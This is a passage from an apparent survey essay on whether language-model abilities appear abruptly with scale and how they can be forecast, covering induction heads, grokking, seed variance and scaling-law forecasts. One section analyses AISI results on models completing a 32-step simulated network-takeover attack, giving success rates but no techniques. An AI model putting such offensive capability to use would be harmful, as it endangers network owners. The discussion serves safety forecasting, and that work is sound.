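A second objection is that the graphs showing small models getting some whole answers right use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still went from under 10% to nearly 100% between the middle-sized models and the largest, a significant jump by any ordinary standard. They are right that the jump is sharp, but it could still be predictable, because a curve that is steep on an ordinary axis can be easy to extend on a logarithmic one. Part of the disagreement comes from treating sharpness and unpredictability as the same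 thing. Their stronger objection is that the Stanford team said its formula "qualitatively" matched the data without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

Berti and colleagues also question the BIG-Bench survey. To identify possible jumps, the Stanford team divided the total improvement across a family of models by the median improvement between neighbouring sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, the team required a ratio above 100, though ratios from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5. Most people would call that a jump, yet it falls below even the looser cut-off of 20. With so few models, a single large step also makes up most of the total improvement, so this formula may miss many jumps. The criticism doesn't affect the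 92% figure, which came from Wei's list and not from the formula.

Berti and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on tasks such as counting and addition, changing only the random seed that sets a model's starting values. Near the size where the ability appeared, the models split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance that a model learned the task rose smoothly with size. The team then gave 80 versions of existing language models further training that included exam questions, and their scores also formed two groups, even on a continuous metric. A graph with one model per size can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on luck. Developers usually train only one model at the largest scale, so the smooth trend would let them estimate only the probability that that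 model will learn a given task.

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text and tested how much models learned about the people in them. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing, and the change was abrupt even when measured by loss, which is as smooth as any metric proposed. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks, using two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. But pooling so many models could hide sharp changes. If each family of models jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will rise gradually.

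The Stanford explanation is strongest for tasks where a model has to produce a long answer and gets credit only if all of it is correct. On multiple-choice exams, Du and colleagues make the stronger case, and the experiments by Zhao and Gu show examples of abrupt change that remain whatever score is used. For most of the abilities on Wei's list, the question is still open, because hardly anyone has tested them with both a suitable smooth score and closely spaced models.

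### When only the whole task counts

For safety purposes, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one, because some dangerous tasks have a threshold for success and an almost complete attack may achieve little. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best score depends on what people care about, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments have similar thresholds.

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on one such task, a simulated attack on a company network, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

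If every step is equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of finishing is s^32, where s is the success rate per step:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 98% is a modest gain by that measure, but it makes the model about 15 times as likely to take over the network. Such differences are hard to measure in advance. On a test of 100 separate steps, a model with a true success rate of 95% would often score two points too high or too low by chance, and two or three points can separate a model that finishes the attack a fifth of the time from one that finishes it half the time.

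AISI's results allow a rough check of this calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. If the model completes each step with probability s and a run ends at the first failure, the expected number of completed steps is s(1 − s^32)/(1 − s). An average of 16 implies that s is about 95.3%, so the model should finish about 22% of its runs, but it finished none. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

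Opus 4.6 also had 10 attempts. With a 22% chance each time, it would fail all 10 about 9% of the time, so bad luck could explain the result. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so on the same assumptions it should finish about 46% of its runs. A model with that success rate would finish 3 or fewer out of 10 about a quarter of the time. Neither result rules out equal steps, but both fall short of the prediction.

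The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others. Mythos Preview's results weakly support this. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, unfinished runs should have stopped after 13 or 14 on average. The failed runs got further than expected although fewer runs finished, which would happen if the hardest steps came late in the attack. Seven runs are too few to be sure of this. The model can also retry a step until it uses up its computing budget, so the steps are not fully independent.

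When steps are unequal, the average number completed is a poor guide to the chance of finishing. An average of 16 out of 32 is consistent with a completion rate anywhere from zero, if every run gets stuck halfway, to 50%, if half the runs finish and half fail at the first step. A model could also complete the first 31 steps every time and always fail at the last. A small improvement that got it past that step would raise the average only from 31 to 32, but the completion rate from zero to 100%.

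Large changes can also come between releases of new models. In May 2026 AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the equal-step assumption, going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 requires the success rate per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. With ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. But the later version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

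This example has limits. An attacker who completes half the steps may still steal something valuable, so harm can occur before the last step. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the chance of finishing is 3% per run, ten independent runs give about a 26% chance of at least one success, so the danger appears earlier and more gradually than the single-run rate suggests. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results do not show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network.

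### Knowing what to measure in advance

The 32-step attack also supports part of the Stanford team's case. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so anyone who looked only at completion rates might have concluded that the danger was far off. Its average of 16 steps was a better warning. The 22% estimate based on that average was probably too high, but for safety planning that is a better mistake than an estimate of zero.

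This kind of evidence weakens the first premise of the argument against relying on forecasts, that some capabilities of larger models cannot be forecast from smaller ones. People often defend this premise by pointing to a score that stayed flat and then shot up. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that such a jump is poor evidence on its own, because the same models may have been improving steadily on a different metric.

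The Stanford researchers have not shown that anyone could have picked out the smoother score beforehand. They studied existing models on tasks already known for their jumps, so they could look for such a score knowing the outcome. A real forecaster has to choose a score before the large model exists, and work out what value of it would mean that the model can do the whole task. Wei and colleagues had loss curves for six tasks, but wrote that these gave them no way to predict the scale at which the abilities would appear. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also do not think the Stanford work fully dispels the notion of emergence. Forecasts written down before training are a better test of whether people can make these choices well.

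A smoother score also helps only with abilities that someone has thought to test for. AISI could count completed steps because its staff had chosen to simulate a network takeover before any model could carry one out.

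## What could make an ability appear abruptly inside a network

Benchmark scores alone have not settled how often abilities appear abruptly. Researchers have also looked inside networks for processes that would produce an abrupt change on any reasonable measure, and they have found several candidates. The evidence is strongest in small networks that learn artificial tasks and weaker in language models. Some of the abrupt changes also turn out to be easy to predict.

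Much of this work follows one network through training, whereas the debate about metrics mostly compares finished models of different sizes. A change can be abrupt during training without causing a jump between finished models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore defines emergence relative to a particular quantity and sequence of models. Once researchers have specified both, they can ask whether a sharp transition is real, an artefact of the measurement, or sharp only in an idealised limit.

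### Induction heads

The best-documented abrupt change in language models is the appearance of a small mechanism that completes repeated patterns. Most language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that contain attention heads. These heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that work in pairs in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already marked "Dursley" as the word that followed "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds that mark and raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

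Induction heads should help with in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The team measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this rise, because the measure is a difference between two losses.

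Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer transformers cannot form them, because the second head needs the output of an earlier layer, and these models never developed much in-context learning. When the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In the other experiment, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

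The case is weaker for large models because the team did not run the removal experiment on them and had only 15 snapshots of each model's training. These models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would have produced induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time.

Later studies have found the same change in simple networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers were trained on an artificial task. Their loss fell suddenly as these circuits formed, and they reached 99.99% accuracy. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three gave very similar results.

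*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) also reports an abrupt internal change in a real language model. Two internal measures of Pythia-1.4B, a public model with 1.4 billion parameters, jumped together between training steps 256 and 512. The study had no snapshot of the model between those steps, so it cannot show how abrupt the change was within that interval.

Induction heads are good evidence that abrupt changes can be real, but not that they are unpredictable. They formed in roughly the same window of training in models of many sizes, so a developer who had watched a small model could have predicted when a larger one would change. In large models, the change came only 1–2% of the way through training. Every finished model with more than one layer had been through it, so it would not cause a jump in ability between small and large finished models.

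### Grokking

In some networks, the abrupt change comes long after training seems to have finished. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all possible problems and learned nearly all of that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to approach a perfect score. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

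Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and then reconstructed its method from its weights. The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two rotations. To choose an answer to a + b, it computes for each candidate c

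cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number that sets the frequency of the wave. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Some wrong answers come close to 1 as well, so the network adds up the waves for five values of k, which reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could check how far earlier snapshots of the network already used it. They kept only the five frequencies and measured the loss, then removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training problems. The results divide training into three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training problems:

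- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training problems and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more, although its ordinary training loss and test loss stayed flat.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly fell. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

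The new method had therefore been forming for 8,000 epochs before it showed in the network's performance on new problems. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended smoother scores for a model's outputs, but test loss is such a score, and it did not reveal the progress. The researchers could detect it only by looking inside the network.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Power and colleagues found long delays when the network had barely enough data to generalise. With more data, performance on new problems followed performance on the training problems more closely. Nanda and colleagues found the same, though training and test loss both still fell sharply after a number of epochs. Plentiful data may therefore remove the delay but not the abrupt change.

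Grokking depends less on the kind of task than it first seemed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Finding it in a large language model is harder, partly because researchers need a different measure. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), which examined 10 snapshots of the OLMoE model, argues that test loss is no longer ideal because it rewards matching a reference answer token by token. A program, for example, can be correct without matching the reference.

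### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

The loss can fall smoothly while single skills jump, because it averages over so much text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, go further and propose that the smooth curve consists entirely of small jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful units first, and usefulness follows a power law. The probability that predicting a given token calls for the k-th unit is

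p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose the loss on a token is b if the model lacks the unit it needs and a if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n units then has an average loss of about

L(n) ≈ a + B · n^(−α)

where B is a constant. This has the same form as a scaling law, with a as the floor. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model.

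The table shows this calculation for α = 0.5, b = 3 and a = 1, where the smallest model has room for 100 skills. The values are invented.

| Relative model size | Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss | Loss where skill 300 is needed | Loss where skill 1,000 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.6% | 1.153 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 200 | 5.4% | 1.108 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.8% | 1.077 | 1 | 3 |
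| 8 | 800 | 2.7% | 1.054 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1.9% | 1.038 | 1 | 1 |

Each doubling in size cuts the gap between the average loss and its floor by about 29%, as a scaling law would predict, but each skill appears all at once. Skill 300 matters for about one token in 13,600, so learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.00015.

Michaud and colleagues also suggest using their model to forecast future capabilities. If networks learn skills in order of usefulness, a forecaster who knows how often a skill would help predict the training text can work out how large a network has to be to learn it. With α = 0.5, a skill that is useful a tenth as often needs a network about 4.6 times as large. For a skill such as finding software flaws, though, the forecaster would first have to estimate that frequency. The skill may also depend on others, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating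 skills as independent may be wrong.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. Each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly once they had enough parameters or data, while their average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data has this structure.

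The evidence that ordinary text has this structure is weak. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They explain the more gradual improvement by arguing that most predictions draw on many skills. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. They also concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

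They also tried to identify separate skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights would have to change to improve each prediction. Their theory and the measured scaling law implied that group sizes would fall with an exponent of −1.08. They found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with quite different exponents.

### Abilities that wait for their slowest component

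Some abilities require several skills at once, so a network can have most of those skills and still lack the ability. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in small image-generating diffusion models (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). They trained the models on pictures of coloured shapes and tested them on combinations missing from the training data, such as a small blue triangle.

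The models produced rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch but kept making most objects red, the most common colour in training. Around the 20th epoch they could produce blue in combinations that differed from a training example in one property. They produced small blue triangles, which differed in two properties, only around the 40th epoch, because they had been slow to learn colour.

Okawa and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. Suppose an ability needs n components, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning each component it still lacks. If the components are independent and the model never forgets one, the chance that it has them all after t steps is

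P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 1%, the table gives the approximate step at which that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Components needed | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

With 100 components, the ability remains very unlikely for more than 300 steps. But its probability then takes 306 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 219 for a single component. The rise looks sudden mainly because of the long wait before it.

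Anyone who measured the components would have plenty of warning. At step 200 the model would have learned about 87 of the 100 on average, although its chance of having learned all of them would be less than one in a million. The full ability is really absent until the model learns the last component, but the number of components learned rises steadily, much like the share of correct tokens in a long answer.

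Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and warn against applying the results directly to large systems. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, combining gender, smiling and hair colour, the pattern only partly held. One new combination appeared before the models had finished learning the training combinations.

### When success depends on the random seed

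*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the seed experiments that Berti and colleagues describe, in which the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But when models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, successful runs appeared suddenly in models with three layers, before success became the most common result. Training only one model of each size would therefore have made the ability seem to require a larger model than it did.

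The split that the team found in language models is less informative about knowledge or reasoning, because it mainly shows which runs had learned the answer format. The team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained it further. When MMLU exam questions made up 10% of the new data, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the runs near zero were not giving valid answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level.

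Even so, such chance variation would be a serious problem for forecasts that use one run per model size. Suppose the probability of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 23% chance of seeing three failures, then a success at the largest. The graph would show a jump, although the underlying probability had risen steadily. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run performs.

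Repeating the small runs would help show whether a model of that size can acquire the skill, since one success is enough to show that it can. If a run at the smallest size has a 10% chance of success, 22 runs give about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Small models need little enough compute to make this practical.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) partly explains the luck involved. In its experiments, models gained abilities abruptly, at times that depended on their starting weights, and larger models gained them earlier and more often. Each gain coincided with the model learning where to direct its attention for the task. Inserting a learned attention pattern into an earlier snapshot of a model could make that snapshot show the ability too. So a model that fails a test may be missing only one component, as in the composition experiments.

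### Warning signs inside the network

These findings suggest that developers could watch for a dangerous ability while it is still forming. Developmental interpretability is the study of how mechanisms inside a network form and change during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that it could let developers detect the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before the behaviour develops, instead of diagnosing it in a finished model.

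Grokking gives the clearest example of such a precursor, but Nanda and colleagues found their measures by analysing the finished network. Someone watching the run for the first time would not have known which five frequencies to follow. The measures were also specific to one task, and the team had no way to predict when performance would jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier snapshots.

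Language models show some early signs as well. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a study in which attention patterns that reflect sentence structure appeared before a drop in loss, though the patterns themselves appeared abruptly. Early signs can also be unreliable. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) examined internal features that come to represent parts of speech and found a correlation of only 0.41 between how specialised each feature was at training step 1,000 and at step 20,000.

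*The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, makes the boldest claim, that the timing of such abilities is not random. It reports a formula, fitted to five Pythia models, that relates when an ability appears to an earlier change inside the network. Without refitting, the formula predicted the timing in six other models, each time within the 25% margin set beforehand and with a median error of 5%, even though the ability's own curve was flat until shortly before it appeared.

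If other researchers confirm this result, it will be direct evidence that internal measures can predict an abrupt change that test scores miss, but it won't yet show that the method works for dangerous abilities. All six models came from the same Pythia family as the five used to fit the formula, though five of the six were trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. The method also requires knowing which internal change comes before the ability.

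A developer could identify the internal change behind an ability by studying a small model that already has it, then watch for the same change while training a larger one. This would not work for an ability that no existing model has, because there would be no finished mechanism to study. Developers would then have to rely on components they can already recognise, or on general signs of internal change that do not reveal what the model is learning.

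The warning may also be short. Induction heads formed during about 1% of a large model's training, or roughly a day in a 100-day run. A sign that appeared a day or two ahead could let a developer pause training or restrict access to the model. It would not leave time to build a safeguard that takes months, unless the developer paused the run until the safeguard was ready.

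## Can a named capability be forecast from smaller models?

A developer who needs months to prepare for an ability has to forecast it from models that already exist. Researchers have done this successfully for some named tasks, in one case using models with a thousandth of the target model's compute. That forecast covered problems the small models could already solve sometimes. For abilities that small models lack, the furthest successful forecast described here was for a model with about four times their compute. A change in training methods can make either kind of forecast wrong.

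### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual forecast has two steps. The developer first uses a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss from its compute. A second curve, which the developer fits to the results of smaller models, then converts loss into accuracy on the task. This curve is usually a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts at the guessing level and flattens out near the top:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^((L − m)/w))

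- L is the model's loss.
- g is the accuracy of pure guessing, for example 25% on questions with four options.
- m is the midpoint, the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.
- w sets the width of the rise, and a smaller w makes it steeper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss has a floor of 1.8 nats, the largest existing model has a loss of 2.4, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above the floor by a third. Ten times the compute then gives a loss of 2.2, and a hundred times gives about 2.07. If m is 2.1 and w is 0.05, accuracy rises from 25% to 34% and then to 73%.

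Both steps can introduce errors. If the largest model's loss turns out to be 2.10 instead of 2.07, its accuracy will be 63%, ten points below the forecast. The same error would hardly matter where the curve is flat, so errors in the loss forecast affect the accuracy forecast most just as an ability is appearing. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that forecasts of task performance "inherit and compound" the difficulties of the loss forecasts they rely on.

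A worse problem arises if every existing model is still guessing. The table compares two curves that differ only in their midpoint.

| Loss | Accuracy if the midpoint is 2.1 | Accuracy if the midpoint is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.4 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 2.2 | 34% | 25.2% |
| 2.07 | 73% | 27% |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.4 can't tell which curve is right. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, roughly seven times the gap between the curves at that loss. The test would need more than 200,000 questions for the gap to be twice the standard error. Yet at a hundred times the compute, one curve predicts a capable model and the other predicts a model barely better than guessing.

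Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use a simpler curve that makes the difficulty plain. Accuracy stays at a base level B until the loss falls below a take-off point T, and then rises in a straight line with slope A:

accuracy = B + A · max(T − L, 0)

If every existing model has a loss above the take-off point T, the second term is zero for all of them. Any slope and any T below the lowest loss so far then fit the data equally well, so the results show only that take-off has not happened yet.

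### Tasks that small models sometimes solve

OpenAI avoided this problem in its best-known forecast, published in the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company predicted both GPT-4's loss and its results on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

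OpenAI did not forecast the average pass rate directly. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the results, and fitted

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = a · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and a and k are positive constants. This measure registers progress that an ordinary average hides. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100, its pass rate on that problem rises by less than one percentage point, but −ln(pass rate) drops from 6.9 to 4.6.

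The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This forecast was made in advance and over a large step in compute, so it shows that at least one downstream capability can be predicted. It doesn't cover abilities that small models lack. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once, given many attempts, because it could not measure very low pass rates. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester needs about 23,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success.

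A forecast of the average logarithm also does not determine the average pass rate, because two models can score the same on OpenAI's measure and have different pass rates. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 10%, while a model with the same score that always solves one problem and solves the other 1% of the time averages 50.5%.

Later work suggests that a thousandfold step in compute is unusually long for a forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examined tests that allow a model several attempts at each problem. It repeatedly fitted a curve to models below some compute limit and checked the forecast for a much larger model. On the benchmark it used, the forecasts were useful if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. With only smaller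 models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

### Abilities that small models lack

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the take-off point itself, using only models that had not reached it. They noticed that finetuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more finetuning data moves the take-off point further in that direction. Their method uses this pattern in four steps:

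1. Collect snapshots of a small model from different points in its pretraining, each with a different loss.
2. Finetune every snapshot on various amounts of data from the task, and record the accuracy.
3. Fit a formula for how the take-off loss T depends on the number of finetuning examples D. They used T(D) = k · (ln D)^a + c.
4. Extend the formula down to the few examples that a normal prompt contains. The result is the forecast for models that have had no finetuning on the task.

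The formula was fitted to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). On all four, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true take-off point.

The team then withheld the later snapshots to test how early the forecast would have worked. For MMLU, it worked using only models with less than a quarter of the compute of the first model to show the ability, a lead of 4.3 times. The lead was 3.9 times for school maths, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for everyday reasoning. The school maths lead is slightly overstated, because it is based on the earliest successful forecast even though a later one narrowly failed.

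Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark called APPS on its first attempt. The team predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept training on the same data.

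This example also shows that an error of 0.1 nats can mean a large error in model size. The predicted take-off was only about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it required a model more than four times as big. So a forecast could pass the team's own test and still be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two or more.

Even so, this is the most direct challenge to the first premise, because the small models had almost no ability when prompted normally. The main weakness is how far ahead the method can predict. Snell and colleagues note that its range falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold step and that high-stakes decisions may need much earlier warning. They also do not know why finetuning moves the take-off point. It may speed up a change inside the network or only bring out an ability that is already there.

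In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled 77 public base models from 21 families. This let them fill the gaps between model sizes that make a steep curve look like a jump. Three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on common benchmarks, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, the first quantity rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, though families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

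The team used these quantities to fit sigmoid curves to performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It predicted how stronger models would do using only models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, or a quarter of that for arithmetic. The team published its curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The team also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that acts over many steps, from the results of weaker models.

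The method cannot by itself give a warning before training, because it predicts a model's performance on a new task from that model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues predicted the same tasks from training compute instead, the errors were much larger, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. A developer could forecast the benchmark scores first, but errors in that forecast would add to the method's own. The method is more useful after training, for estimating the result of an expensive test from cheaper ones.

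Kearns later argued that the main underlying quantity is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method overfits the chosen benchmarks and so generalises poorly to new tasks. His alternative, which treats size and capability separately and allows for measurement error, was more accurate on tasks outside the fit. This matters for safety because a measure that mostly tracks size will work best for tasks that improve along with everything else, and would be worse at predicting a dangerous ability that departed from the general trend.

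### Why many tasks do not follow a clean curve

Some of the difficulty comes from the format of the tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how each step in scoring multiple-choice questions affects the correlation between a model's results and its compute, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Once they compared the correct answer with the other options, this share fell to about 40%. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

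A model's multiple-choice score also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it divides the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Correctly forecasting the 40% is therefore not enough to predict the score.

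These shifts need not cancel out over many questions, because a change in the probability of a wrong option affects accuracy only if that option can compete with the correct one. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's earlier work recommended as a smoother measure, did not restore the relationship either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question.

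This explains much of the trouble with multiple-choice tests but less about the abilities they are meant to measure. OpenAI's coding forecast had no wrong options to track, since a program either passes its tests or fails. We also can't infer from a weak correlation on single questions how far off a forecast for a whole benchmark would be.

But irregular results are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

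In the GPT-4 report, Hindsight Neglect is a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI used the task to show that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

The 39% figure doesn't measure the share of all abilities that can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so a clean sigmoid would count as irregular. Some irregularities also came from the experiments. BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, showed no trend in one set of models, but only because their losses were too similar. Another set with a wider range of losses showed the trend more clearly. Lourie and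 colleagues add that better techniques may overcome the difficulties they found.

Still, a forecaster can't know beforehand whether a new ability will improve predictably with scale. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study and changed direction in another, although both studies used models trained on the same text. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options.

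The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, to compare models trained on two collections of text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

Later work suggests that training data is the main thing to hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in August 2026, cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Snell and colleagues had already found that two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text acquired the MMLU ability at different losses, even though the team measured both losses on the same text. Berti and colleagues warn that loss can stop predicting capability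 altogether when the data shifts.

### What stays stable as methods change

Developers constantly change their data and methods, especially in post-training. The most detailed study of how this affects forecasts is Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They estimate the accuracy a developer can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the time. Their data are about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their own tests of 2,400 models.

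For each benchmark, they drew a line that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall on or below. They call it the capability boundary. They used the 98% level instead of the best score because single results can be outliers. The line is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b · log₁₀ C)))

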